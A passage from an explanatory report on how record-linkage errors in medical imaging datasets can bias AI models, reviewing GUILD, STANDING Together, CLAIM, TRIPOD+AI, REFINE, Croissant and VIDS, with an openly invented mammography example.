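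Item 1b concerns how easy the records are to link. The provider should explain how staff collected identifying details, when they last updated them, what checks they ran, and whether they replaced names with codes. A surname that a clinic last checked ten years ago may not match a register entry made last month. If the provider replaced names with irreversible codes before linkage, nobody can find out whether misspelt names caused missed matches.

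The provider should also disclose any linkage within its own dataset, such as the matching of returning patients' records in English hospital statistics, because errors in that linkage carry over into every later linkage with another source.

### GUILD step 2: linkage

The linker should first describe the linkage method (item 2a). This includes the identifying details used, how often each was missing, how the linker cleaned them and removed duplicates, the matching rules or scores, the blocking, and how the linker handled records with several possible matches.

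Cleaning rules change the results of data linkage. As an example of good reporting, Benchimol and colleagues quote a study that blanked out NHS numbers such as 9999999999 and first names such as "Baby" before linking. Otherwise, records of two different people with the same placeholder number would have matched on NHS number. Cleaning can also make linkage worse, because the more a linker standardises names and dates, the more often records of two different people will look alike.

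Item 2b is a marker for each linked record that shows how certain the link is. With rule-based matching, it can be the number of the pass that joined the two records, since linkers usually try strict rules before looser ones. With score-based matching, it is the match score. Gilbert and colleagues also suggest listing every candidate above the threshold, where possible, so that users can see whether a woman's cancer record was the only candidate or scored only slightly higher than another.

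Item 2c covers aggregate information about the linkage: how many records in each source were and were not linked, a flow diagram of the steps, a table comparing linked and unlinked people, and weights that make the linked group resemble the source. The table shows most directly who is missing. If 8% of linked patients and 30% of unlinked patients are under 30, a training set of linked patients will contain too few young people.

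Most screened women have no cancer and so should have no link to a cancer register. A table comparing women with and without a link would therefore mainly show how women with cancer differ from healthy women. For women known from another source to have cancer, an informative table would instead compare those whom linkage found with those it missed.

Item 2d covers error rates and how the linker estimated them, for example against a reference sample. Gilbert and colleagues mention infants and elderly people as groups that may need separate figures. An imaging developer should also give separate figures for ethnic groups, because earlier linkage studies found differences between them. The item gives sensitivity and specificity as example measures. When the disease is rare, the share of links that are correct is more useful than specificity, as the earlier example of 100,000 scanned people showed.

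The last two items concern the linker as an organisation. Under item 2e, the linker should describe its disclosure controls, such as replacing exact ages with age bands or adding random noise. A developer who finds no difference between women of 50 and 59 needs to know whether the linker put them in the same band. Under item 2f, linkers should publish a list of past linkages and the studies that used them, and include people who understand linkage error on the committees that approve projects.

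### GUILD steps 3 and 4: analysis and reporting

Analysts should explain how they allowed for linkage error, what they assumed, and how much the results change under other assumptions. The pass number or match score lets them do this.

Suppose a test set includes 240 women with linked cancers, 200 joined by an exact match and 40 by a lower-scoring match. A model flags 164 of the 200 (82%) but only 24 of the 40 (60%). Some of the weaker links may be false, and the model may have been right not to flag those women. If it flags 8% of healthy women, about 12 of the 40 links would have to be false to explain the whole drop. Staff then check the 40 links and find three false ones, which would explain only about a quarter of the drop. The model therefore probably finds a smaller share of cancers in women with poor records, although 40 women are too few to be sure. Without markers showing how each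 woman's records were linked, the developer would see only an overall sensitivity of 78%.

Analysts who receive no markers can compare the linked data with the source or with outside figures. If linkage finds cancer in 4 of every 1,000 screened women and the national rate at the same ages is 6 in 1,000, missed matches are one likely reason.

Under step 4, authors should report the information from the other steps where possible, along with the items in RECORD. Gilbert and colleagues accept that privacy rules may prevent authors from publishing small counts, and suggest giving these counts only to approved users.

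### A specimen statement for a mammography dataset

The statement below is invented, including its place names and numbers. It applies the GUILD items to mammograms linked to a cancer register.

> The Eastmoor screening service supplied mammograms of 62,400 women aged 50 to 70 whom it screened between 2016 and 2018, then removed 310 who had opted out of research, leaving 62,090. The Eastmoor cancer register supplied 2,150 entries for women diagnosed with breast cancer from 2016 to 2021. Because the register covers only Eastmoor residents, the dataset counts the 1,900 women who moved away as cancer-free only until they left. Receptionists recorded each woman's name, date of birth, postcode and health number, but 6% of women had no health number. The linker blanked out placeholder numbers. Pass 1 joined records with the same health number and date of birth. Pass 2 took the remaining pairs with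 the same year of birth or postcode district, scored them on name, date of birth and postcode, and accepted scores of 18 or more. Pass 1 linked 1,116 women and pass 2 linked 124, a total of 1,240. Of these, 130 are Asian, 30 of them from pass 2. The other 910 register entries have no link, and most probably belong to women the service did not screen. Staff checked random samples of links against hospital notes and found 1 false link among 250 from pass 1 and 3 among 50 from pass 2. To count missed matches, the linker used 700 women whose cancer the hospital's own laboratory had confirmed. A mammogram has the label "cancer" if the register dates a cancer in the same breast to the 12 months after the image. Each such label comes with its pass number and match score.

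| Women with laboratory-confirmed cancer (invented) | Total | Linked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 560 | 543 | 17 (3%) |
| Asian | 80 | 70 | 10 (13%) |
| Black | 60 | 52 | 8 (13%) |
| All | 700 | 665 | 35 (5%) |

| Characteristic (invented) | Linked women (665) | Missed women (35) |
|---|---|---|
| No health number | 4% | 54% |
| Tumour larger than 20 mm | 31% | 34% |

The linkage rate in this example depends on the denominator. The 1,240 linked women are 58% of the register's entries and 2% of the women screened, while linkage found 95% of the cancers that the laboratory had confirmed. Only the last figure shows how well the linkage worked, so a paper that reported only "a match rate of 58%" would be accurate but wouldn't help readers judge the linkage. This is why Bohensky and colleagues want authors to justify the denominator.

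The group figures show that the labels are less accurate for Asian and Black women. The sample of Asian women is small, so linkage could be finding anywhere from 78% to 93% of their cancers, but even the top of that range is below the 95% to 98% for White women. If linkage found 130 cancers in Asian women and missed one in eight, about 19 more Asian women with cancer are recorded in the dataset as cancer-free. Tumour size is similar in linked and missed women, so there is no sign that the missed cancers are unusually easy or hard to see, although 35 women are too few to rule this out.

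Dropping pass 2 to keep only the exact matches would remove about 7 false links, but also about 117 true ones. It would lose 10% of all linked cancers and 23% of those in Asian women. Finding the missing health numbers would be a better remedy, since more than half of the missed women had none.

The developer should also disclose a weakness of the reference sample, which consists of cancers that the hospital itself had confirmed. Women whose cancer appeared between screens may have gone to another hospital and been recorded there with a different spelling of their name or a different address, so linkage may miss more of them than the table shows.

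GUILD's items concern linking records to the right person. They don't cover which of that person's scans, or which breast, a diagnosis belongs to. Imaging developers therefore also have to report their rule for labelling images, because an image can get the wrong label even when the patient is right, as the MIMIC-CXR and EMBED examples showed.

### How fully studies report linkage

Most published studies disclose far less than the specimen. *The reporting of studies using routinely collected health data was often insufficient* examined 41 linked studies published in 2012, before RECORD existed, and found that only 12 (29%) reported the linkage adequately.

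Later reviews found somewhat better reporting. *Evaluation of reporting quality of cohort studies using real-world data* (2023) found that 28 of 66 linked studies reported the linkage method in full and another 28 in part, under a test its authors call not very strict. *Adherence to RECORD reporting guidelines among observational studies* (Zhao, Ushcatz and colleagues, 2025) scored 192 articles from eight leading medical journals. About 62% of the linked studies met item 12.3, and about 11% included a linkage diagram, which RECORD only suggests. These reviews used different tests on different journals, so the rising percentages are weak evidence of a trend. Zhao and colleagues found no clear improvement in their sample between 2016 and 2023.

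Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a journal's endorsement of RECORD helps. Four of the eight journals endorse it, including The BMJ and PLoS Medicine, and their articles met 69.8% of all RECORD items, compared with 71.6% in the other four. The endorsing journals did better on item 12.3 (68% of 78 linked studies, against 56% of 66), but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Two of the study's authors co-chair the RECORD steering committee, so the result ran against their interests. Endorsement meant different things at different journals, and the study suggests that journals require authors to submit a completed checklist.

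A study can meet RECORD item 12.3 just by describing its linkage method and how the linkage was checked. Studies much less often report the figures that reveal unequal linkage. Of the 15 French studies that Ranchon and colleagues assessed, 11 gave a linkage rate, 4 compared matched with unmatched records, and 1 gave the sensitivity and specificity of the linkage. *Research using population-based administration data integrated with longitudinal data* reviewed 30 linked studies of child protection. Their median score was 93% for general quality but 23% for reporting linkage as GUILD and RECORD recommend, and only three described the linkage in enough detail.

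Clinical trials are no better at reporting data linkage. *The reporting of health systems data use in primary results publications* (Thompson, Bobou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 49 publications from 46 trials, almost all run entirely in the UK, that had received data from sources such as NHS records and disease registers. Of these, 29 reported that they had linked data, 8 gave the proportion of participants linked, and 7 described the linkage method. None reported everything that CONSORT-ROUTINE requires.

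All eight publications that reported the proportion of participants linked gave a figure of at least 96%. Trials have participants' consent and often their NHS numbers, so high rates are plausible. Authors with lower rates may also have been less likely to report them. One of the eight publications reported a trial of CT screening for lung cancer, so rates this high are feasible in imaging research.

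The trial review is limited as evidence about the guideline because only 13 of the 49 publications appeared after 2021, when CONSORT-ROUTINE came out, and some trials may not have used their linked data for the main result. Thompson and colleagues found that reporting after that date improved slightly on some items and declined slightly on linkage.

None of these reviews covers imaging datasets, whose reporting may be better or worse. Fuller reporting also doesn't guarantee a better study. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.19) between the share of RECORD items a study met and its quality score.

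### Why the information is missing

Authors sometimes leave out linkage details for lack of space or interest, but often they never had the details. The hospital, the register, the linker and the analyst may be four organisations, and each knows only part of what happened, partly because the separation principle keeps names apart from health data.

Gilbert and colleagues give the example of babies who die in their first day or two, whose records are harder to link to their mothers' because some die before they have a name or an NHS number. The linker cannot notice this pattern because the identifying details do not include death, and the analyst sees only the linked babies, who have a low death rate. In imaging, the linker would not know that most of the unlinked women were imaged on one clinic's old scanner, and the analyst would not know that most of them had two-part surnames.

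Pseudonymisation can make it impossible to check which kinds of name failed to match. When GUILD was published, for example, Britain's Office for National Statistics protected privacy by replacing names and numbers with irreversible codes before linking records.

Even analysts who could compare linked and unlinked cases do not always do so. *Procedure-level data linkage to drive improvement in case ascertainment* (2025) linked Australia's breast device registry to hospital records. The paper warned that unlinked cases can bias results, but left the comparison to future research.

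### Sharing linkage information without sharing names

Much of the information GUILD recommends reporting does not identify anyone. A match score of 21 or a note that a record was linked in pass 2 does not reveal a woman's name, so the linker can send such details to the analyst with the list of paired numbers.

Aggregate tables can combine information that no single organisation is allowed to see in full. In the Eastmoor example, the table of missed cancers would take three steps:

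1. The hospital gives the linker the temporary numbers of the 700 women with laboratory-confirmed cancer.
2. The linker returns the same numbers, each marked "linked" or "not linked".
3. The hospital, which already holds the women's ethnicity and tumour size, counts each group and publishes the totals.

The linker learns that the 700 women are a test sample, which reveals their diagnosis unless the hospital mixes in other patients. The hospital learns which of its patients were not linked, and the analyst receives only totals. Gilbert and colleagues recommend that the analyst and the linker agree in advance which characteristics to compare.

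Some linkage centres produce standard reports. Population Data BC in Canada links health records to a register of the province's population. *A proposed approach for standardized reporting of data linkage processes and results* (Zhao, Jarrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a template that the centre's staff wrote after surveying users. It covers the data sources, the method and the results, including a chart of match scores for linked and unlinked pairs. Even without a reference sample, readers can use the chart to judge how uncertain the links are. If the scores form two well-separated groups, few links are in doubt, but if the groups overlap, the choice of threshold greatly affects which records are linked.

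A standard report saves the people linking the data from explaining each linkage separately, but it cannot cover every use. An overall linkage rate may be enough for an epidemiologist studying hospital costs but not for a developer who needs error rates by ethnic group.

Small counts remain difficult to report. Under a rule that suppresses numbers below 10, Eastmoor could not publish that linkage missed 8 Black women. It could merge groups, which would hide the difference between them, or give the full table only to approved users.

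Meinecke and colleagues call for shared benchmarks for evaluating linkage, so that users can judge whether an error rate is good or bad. Until such benchmarks exist, developers have to decide what is good enough for their model. They should request the score for each link and the error rates for each group before the linkage starts, while the linker still has the names and can check a sample.

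## What dataset documentation standards ask for

GUILD covers how records are linked. Broader standards cover other things a developer needs to know, including which patients are in a dataset, which are missing and how its makers obtained the labels. These standards apply to three kinds of text that are easy to confuse, and the invented Eastmoor mammograms illustrate the differences between these texts.

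- Dataset documentation describes the dataset itself. The Eastmoor staff write it once, and everyone who downloads the images reads the same account.
- Study reporting describes one use of the dataset. A team that trains a model on 40,000 of the women and tests it on 10,000 others explains in its paper how it chose them and how well the model worked. Another team would make different choices and write a different paper.
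- Machine-readable metadata stores facts in fixed fields for software to read, such as the age attached to one mammogram or the list of source datasets in a MAP profile. It can form part of a dataset's documentation.

A good paper cannot make up for missing dataset documentation, because a team can describe its own work in full and still not know that data linkage missed more cancers in Asian women.

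### Datasheets and Healthsheet

Modern dataset documentation in AI goes back largely to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, stating its purpose and the conditions under which it works. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposes the same for datasets, with questions about why the makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it.

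Two of the questions bear directly on bias. One is whether the dataset identifies subgroups, such as age groups, and how many people are in each. The other is whether the makers observed each value directly, received it from the person concerned or derived it from other data, and how they verified any value they did not observe. A cancer label copied from a register is derived from other data, so a careful answer for Eastmoor would include the check against the hospital laboratory. But the question does not mention linkage, and a maker who assumes the register is correct could easily leave the check out.

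In 2022 Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues adapted the questions for health data and called the result Healthsheet. They interviewed researchers and tried the questions on three public datasets, which held electronic health records, clinical trial data and results from smartphone tests. None was a medical imaging dataset. The interviewees thought documentation was a good way to find a dataset's weaknesses, but few groups produced it consistently.

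### How STANDING Together was agreed

STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability) builds on the Datasheets and Healthsheet questionnaires but concentrates on bias. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build datasets and 11 for people who use them. The paper advises using one of the questionnaires alongside STANDING Together, which leaves out some general matters and does not prescribe a layout.

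The project began in December 2021. The team reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items, which it then put through a Delphi process:

1. In the first online round, 194 people voted on each item and commented.
2. In the second, 106 people voted on amended versions.
3. In the third, 71 people voted on one extra item that had come out of a public consultation.
4. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham for two days. They discussed the 31 items and one new one, and removed three.

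No items were dropped in the online rounds, where exclusion required at least 75% of voters to agree, so the 26 people at the Birmingham meeting made all the cuts. There, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may accept most items without examining them, and that strong voices can sway a meeting. The online voters' comments changed the wording, but their votes are only weak evidence that each item is necessary.

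The University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI* lists the project's reach as more than 350 experts from 58 countries, but the 58 include countries where people only read the draft on the project's website. The online voters came from 25 countries, and about 16% of them were members of the public. A further committee of 12 people with experience of health inequality met every three months to advise on content and language.

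### What dataset makers should document

Of the 18 items for dataset makers, six cover the dataset's identity, origin and purpose, three cover the people in it, six cover sources of bias, and three cover ethics and public involvement.

Under item 1.1d, dataset makers should describe where the data came from, why they chose that source and what they told patients about the use of their data. The same illness can look different in data from different settings. Trial staff have to complete a form for every participant, so a trial may record ethnicity more fully than routine care does, but its entry rules exclude some patients. For data from routine care, makers should also explain how the health system is funded and who can use it, because a hospital that treats mainly insured patients will supply few images of people without insurance.

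Item 1.1e covers sampling, the choice of which data to take from the origin or from a source dataset. Makers should explain the sampling rule, the reason for it and its effect on the mix of patients. An example is OPTIMAM's rule of keeping a quarter of the women without cancer. If makers pool several sources, they should also explain how they chose the sources and reconciled different categories, for example when one hospital records five ethnic groups and another records 18.

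Under item 1.1f, dataset makers describe changes over time in the patients, medical practice or equipment. Users often cannot detect these changes themselves. For example, the Boston team that made MIMIC-CXR shifted each patient's dates by a different amount, so users cannot tell from the dates when the hospital replaced a scanner.

Under items 1.2a to 1.2c, makers list the groups in the dataset, explain the categories and name any groups they know to be missing, with the reason. Leaving adults out of a dataset of children's X-rays is harmless, but missing people with impaired mobility because they could not travel to the clinic is not. Makers also report how they obtained each attribute, whether they merged categories, and what share of entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Alderman and colleagues prefer attributes that patients reported themselves, and recommend releasing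 the original entries as well as any altered ones.

If attributes could identify or endanger patients, makers should publish totals instead of each patient's attributes. In some countries, for example, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment. Totals show whether a group is scarce, but users cannot calculate a model's results for that group from them, even though the dataset can comply fully with the item.

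The six items on bias cover:

- limits that affect the whole dataset, including ones the makers only suspect (1.3a);
- changes to the data, and any synthetic data (1.3b);
- missing data, especially if more is missing for one group (1.3c);
- bias from measurement and processing, such as oximeters (devices that estimate oxygen in the blood) that read too high on darker skin (1.3d);
- people whom data collection excluded, for example because a questionnaire was in one language (1.3e);
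- labels, including who chose them, how they produced them and which are at high risk of bias (1.3f).

In the table below, both columns answer the same items for Eastmoor. All the details are invented.

| Item | Answer of little use | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin (1.1d) | Screening mammograms | Routine screening at three clinics, 2016 to 2018, free of charge. A leaflet told women that researchers might use their images. |
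| Sampling (1.1e) | All available images | All women aged 50 to 70 whom the clinics screened, except 310 who opted out |
| Groups (1.2a) | A diverse population | White 78%, Asian 9%, Black 6%, mixed or other 2%, not stated 5% |
| Attributes (1.2b) | Ethnicity included | Women's own answers for 71%, copies of hospital entries for 24%, none for 5%. Five groups, merged from 18. |
| Exclusion (1.3e) | None known | 72% of invited White women attended, and 58% of invited Asian women |
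| Labels (1.3f) | Confirmed cancers | Cancer register entries. Linkage missed 3% of laboratory-confirmed cancers in White women and 13% in Asian and Black women. |

Alderman and colleagues want dataset makers to write a reflective statement for each item in their standard instead of ticking yes or no, and to explain any item they cannot meet. They regard disclosed limits as a strength of a dataset. This approach makes the standard usable in countries with different population groups and laws, and discourages makers from hiding problems to get a better score. It also makes compliance hard to measure, since two reviewers could disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

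The flexibility was partly a compromise between makers who wanted less work and others who wanted a long list of specific requirements. The project was originally funded for work on bias related to race and ethnicity, but participants concluded that the relevant attributes vary too much between settings for a fixed list. The drawback is that a maker can leave out an attribute by deciding it is not relevant.

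Dataset creators who build on an existing dataset can refer to its documentation if it is still accurate for the new one, but often it is not. If someone takes 5,000 pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, the description of where the images came from still holds, but the original figures for age, sex and disease no longer describe the images in the new dataset.

### What dataset users should do

The 11 items for users follow a developer's work from choosing data to releasing a product. Users should supply documentation for every dataset they used, even if they cannot share the data (2.1a). Before testing, they should name the groups that may be at risk of worse results, drawing on published research, specialists and patients (2.2a). The data should include the intended patients and these groups, and users should report any that are scarce or absent (2.2b).

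Dataset users should then report the model's performance for each named group, with a measure of uncertainty (2.2d), and look for unexpected gaps in other groups (2.2e). If a developer compares 20 further groups with everyone else, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one gap is likely to appear by chance. Alderman and colleagues let developers, evaluators and auditors decide which gaps to investigate.

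Users should also disclose any use of patients' attributes, including indirect use (2.2c). For example, a model that uses insurance status may in effect use race. If users tried to narrow a gap between groups, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each, they should explain the method and its results (2.2f). The standard does not endorse such methods, because researchers still disagree about them.

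The remaining items cover the limits of the data (2.3a), differences between the dataset's purpose and the product's (2.3b), earlier bias assessments (2.3c), and plans to monitor and reduce any risk that remains (2.4a).

Suppose a developer at Eastmoor names Asian women in advance as a group at risk. The model flags 104 of the 130 linked cancers in Asian women (80%, 95% interval 72% to 86%) and 870 of the 1,000 in White women (87%, 95% interval 85% to 89%). Under item 2.2d, the developer reports both figures, whose intervals just overlap.

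Item 2.3a then adds the linkage errors. About 19 more cancers in Asian women and 31 in White women have no link. The model's true sensitivity would be 70% for Asian women and 84% for White women if it flagged none of these cancers, and 83% and 87% if it flagged them all. The best case for Asian women is slightly below the worst case for White women, so missed links alone do not explain the gap, although chance still could. The developer can make this calculation only because the Eastmoor staff disclosed the error rates for each group.

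### Where linkage appears in STANDING Together

None of the 29 recommendations mentions data linkage, but the accompanying explanations mention it twice. The explanation of item 1.2b gives linkage from other datasets and imputation, which fills gaps with estimated values, as examples of how a computer can generate an attribute. Dataset makers should explain the method because it can cause bias. The explanation of item 1.2c describes linkage as a privacy risk, because someone who joins several datasets about the same people may be able to identify them.

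Other items cover linkage without naming it. The dataset summary (1.1a) should explain how to tell individuals apart if some have several records, which depends on linkage within the hospital's own files. Item 1.3f applies to register labels because the makers assigned them. Item 1.3d covers processing errors that differ between groups, which fairly describes unequal linkage error.

A careful dataset maker would therefore report linkage errors, but one who reads the items literally could miss them. This is most likely with item 1.3c, on missing data. A missed register entry leaves no blank in the dataset, so a maker who counts empty cells would report in good faith that no labels are missing.

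### Checklists for studies

Four checklists cover papers about medical AI models, and imaging researchers may need more than one of them.

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates the main checklist for imaging AI, which first appeared in 2020. A panel of 72 people completed two rounds of voting on the items, and the new version has 44. Authors who use it answer yes, no or "not applicable" to each. The update replaces "ground truth" with "reference standard" because the label may itself be uncertain. It also discourages the word "validation", which some readers take as proof that a model works, and adds an item on how staff took the images.

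TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 main items for studies of models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a disease. STARD-AI, which Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses disease. It adds or changes 18 items in STARD, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic tests.

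*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 reporting items for studies of foundation models and large language models. The 54 experts who voted came from 16 countries, and more than two-thirds of the whole development group specialised in AI for radiology. An item needed 75% support to stay, a stricter rule than STANDING Together used online, but all 39 original items passed in the first round. Mese and colleagues did not test the checklist with outside users before release.

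The table compares the four with GUILD. Numbers in brackets are item numbers.

| | GUILD | CLAIM (2024) | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | People, area and number of records in each source (1a) | Sources, and how well they fit the intended patients (7) | Type of source, reason for choosing it, representativeness (5a) | Whether the data come from routine care, the study itself or an open repository | Name, version, number and type of sites, release date (4.1, 4.2, 4.4) |
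| Method of linkage | Identifying details, cleaning, matching rules, blocking (2a) | No item | No item | No item | Only the pairing of images with reports (4.8) |
| Linkage errors | Error rates, and a comparison of linked and unlinked people (2c, 2d) | No item | No item | No item | No item |
| Groups in the data | Characteristics of linked and unlinked people (2c) | Patients' characteristics in the training and test sets (36) | Patients' characteristics, and differences between demographic groups (20b) | Patients' characteristics | Patients' characteristics, and any scarce groups (4.6) |
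| Results by subgroup | Outside its scope | No separate item | Performance for key subgroups, with confidence intervals (23a) | Assessments of bias and fairness, if the authors made any | Performance by subgroup (5.4) |

CLAIM is the only one of the four written specifically for imaging, but it has no separate item for subgroup results. An author could describe patients' age and sex in every part of the data, report only an overall AUROC, and still answer yes to the items on patient characteristics and performance. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, by Koçak, Köse and colleagues, found considerable gaps in how papers report even the items CLAIM includes.

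REFINE has the most detailed items on data leakage. It asks authors to give the date a dataset became public (item 4.4), because foundation models trained later may have used it. MIMIC-CXR, for example, has been public since 2019, so it may be in the training data of many current models. REFINE's website defines testing as a single, final evaluation on unseen data, whose results have not influenced the model's design. REFINE also asks authors to explain how they kept the training and test data apart, for example by patient, date or hospital (item 4.10).

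### The linkage facts that are missing

Neither STANDING Together nor any of the four checklists asks for the facts about linked labels that GUILD covers: how complete the identifying details were, how the linker matched records, the error rates overall and for each group, how linked and missed patients differ, and how certain each link is. They also don't ask whether a patient with no link counts as healthy, and until what date. GUILD leaves that decision to the analyst.

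The checklists arguably don't need to name these facts because their general items already include them. Under CLAIM, authors should describe the reference standard well enough for a reader to replicate it (item 14) and discuss its potential errors and biases (item 15). Nobody could replicate the Eastmoor labels without knowing the matching rules, so these two items, read strictly, cover most of these facts.

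The weakness of this argument is that authors won't think to report linkage unless they already recognise it as a source of error. CLAIM's explanation of the reference standard covers annotators, their training and how often they disagree, but a study that takes its labels from a register has no annotators. Most reviewers would probably accept the sentence "we obtained cancer diagnoses from the regional register".

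TRIPOD+AI addresses the problem more directly but can still fail to reveal it. Under item 8a, authors state whether they assessed the outcome the same way in every sociodemographic group. Eastmoor could truthfully answer yes because the linker applied the same rules to every woman, even though those rules missed more cancers in Asian and Black women.

Developers can close the gap themselves by adding a GUILD statement like the Eastmoor specimen to the dataset's documentation under item 1.3f of STANDING Together. Later papers can then cite it under CLAIM's items on the reference standard.

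### Documentation that software can read

Written documentation takes time to read and compare. A developer considering 50 datasets might prefer to search for those that record ethnicity and include at least 500 cancers, which is possible only if these facts are in fixed fields. Several efforts aim to provide such fields. RSNA's *Data for AI* describes ATLAS, a searchable catalogue that presents imaging datasets and models on standard cards. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* comes from Bridge2AI, a US research programme that creates large health datasets, and builds on an earlier government report that listed provenance among the main requirements.

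Croissant is the most general of these formats. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released it in 2024 for machine learning datasets of any kind. A Croissant file sits beside the data and describes four things:

- the dataset as a whole, such as its name, licence and publisher;
- the files, with a checksum for each;
- the structure, for example that a row in a table belongs to the image with the same number;
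- the role of each field in machine learning, for example which column is the label and which images form the test set.

Common machine learning software can load a dataset from its Croissant file, so developers do not have to write new code for each dataset. An extension for responsible AI adds fields on how people collected and labelled the data, and on known biases and limits. These fields mostly hold free text, so software can check that they are filled in but not whether the answers are good. Sites such as Hugging Face generate basic Croissant files automatically, and these can list the columns of a table but cannot explain how a hospital chose its patients.

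*VIDS* (Verified Imaging Dataset Standard) is stricter and specific to medical images. Joan Muthu and John Shalen of Princeton Medical Systems specify the folders, file names and accompanying text files that a dataset must have. A program then checks whether the dataset follows 21 rules. Fifteen of the rules apply to prototypes, and all 21 apply to datasets for publication or submission to a regulator. The extra six cover the division into training and test sets and data quality, including agreement between annotators.

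The standard's main innovation is a provenance record for every annotation, such as an outline that a radiologist drew around a tumour. The record has fields for who made the annotation, their qualifications, the software, the date, the time it took and who checked it. To pass, a record needs only the annotator's name or code and either the date or the software. Muthu and Shalen deliberately set this minimum low because, they argue, an incomplete record at least lets a buyer or user see what is missing. They state that the standard enforces documentation, not quality.

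Their own example, LIDC-Hybrid-100, consists of 100 CT scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest scans that radiologists had marked for lung nodules. It passed all 21 rules even though its record names a panel instead of a person and 11 of the scans have no annotations. The record names a panel because the original project had hidden its radiologists' identities. The 11 scans have no annotations because only one radiologist had marked a nodule in them and the method needed at least two.

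Muthu and Shalen chose the 100 scans with the thinnest slices among those with at least 100 slices. This may favour patients from hospitals with newer scanners. Item 1.1e of STANDING Together would require dataset makers to discuss that effect, but none of the 21 rules does.

None of the rules concerns linkage either, and Croissant has no dedicated field for linkage errors, though adding one would be simple. If Eastmoor used such a field to store the share of laboratory-confirmed cancers that linkage found in each group (0.97 for White women, 0.87 for both Asian and Black women), software could warn developers who loaded the data that the labels were less complete for Asian and Black women.

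### The VIDS audit of four public datasets

Muthu and Shalen also scored four well-known datasets on 22 items that VIDS covers: LIDC-IDRI, CheXpert, BraTS (a set of brain tumour scans) and the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (ten tasks on different organs). A dataset got one point for each item that was present and machine-readable, and half a point for each item present in another form, such as in a published paper.

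| | LIDC-IDRI | BraTS | CheXpert | Decathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder structure and description (6) | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Image files (3) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Annotations (4) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Provenance of annotations (5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training and test sets (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (22) | 6 (27%) | 8.5 (39%) | 4.5 (20%) | 6.5 (30%) |

The average is 29% overall, 25% for quality and 8% for provenance. The standard's developers also did the scoring and name no outside scorer. They published their criteria, so others can check the results, but another scorer might have awarded half points differently.

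The choice of points matters more than who awarded them. Datasets earn several points for following VIDS's own conventions, such as including a file that marks the folder as a dataset, and all four datasets are older than the standard. Leaving out the six points for structure, where this is most obvious, only raises the average from 29% to 30%. But other points also fit some datasets badly. CheXpert's training labels come from software that read radiologists' reports, so there are no annotator qualifications to list for them. The 29% is therefore a better measure of how closely the datasets resemble VIDS than of how well their makers documented them.

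The 8% covers only the provenance of the labels. The five provenance points in *VIDS* are the annotator's identity and qualifications, the software, the date and the quality check. They do not include data origin, and CheXpert scored zero although its makers state that the X-rays come from Stanford. The score is good evidence that these datasets rarely record who made each label and how, at least in a form that software can read, but it does not show that the hospitals that took the images are unknown.

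### A checklist for usable public datasets

A newer checklist, TRAM-AI, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, covers whether developers can use a public imaging dataset. According to *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026), 33 experts from several countries rated 16 draft items on how critical and feasible they were. They dropped one as impractical and merged another, which left 14.

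The team then tried the checklist on ten public datasets. Compliance was 90% for storing the data on a trusted site, removing patients' identities and mapping files to patients. It was only 30% for providing a standard key that assigns each case to the training or test set, and 10% for providing an automatic check that the downloaded files are intact.

Yesil concludes that public datasets often remain unusable and warns that developers cannot reliably avoid data leakage without the key. Both claims are too strong for these results. Ten datasets are too few to represent the thousands of public ones. And if a dataset maps each file to a patient, as nine of these ten apparently did, developers can divide it by patient themselves. But two teams with different test sets could not tell whether a better score came from a better model or from easier patients.

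## Does documenting data make models fairer?

Documentation standards rest on the expectation that people who know more about their data will build fairer models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) lists the mitigation of unwanted bias among the possible benefits. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. Someone can find out the facts that matter, such as how a hospital chose its patients.
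2. The people who make the dataset write those facts down.
3. Developers read and understand them.
4. Developers then change the data, the model or its intended use.
5. The change helps the patients for whom the model worked worst.

For documentation to help patients, a fault in the data has to pass through all five steps. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about one fault in six would get through. Nobody knows the real rates, and there is less evidence for the later steps.

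### Finding out the facts

Many facts about a dataset are easy to establish while its makers are building it and hard to establish later. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed methods of documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence on their use. They point out that nobody can tell from the finished system how people labelled the data or what reviews they carried out, so they recommend recording these things during the work. Nobody can work out sampling rules such as OPTIMAM's by counting the files, either.

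Some facts about a dataset are held by someone other than its maker. For example, a maker who receives linked labels may need whoever linked the records to estimate the error rates. Other facts, such as a cancer that no doctor diagnosed, are not in any record. Makers who start documenting early can therefore describe the origin and selection of their images well, but they may never know how many of their labels are wrong in each group.

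### Writing them down

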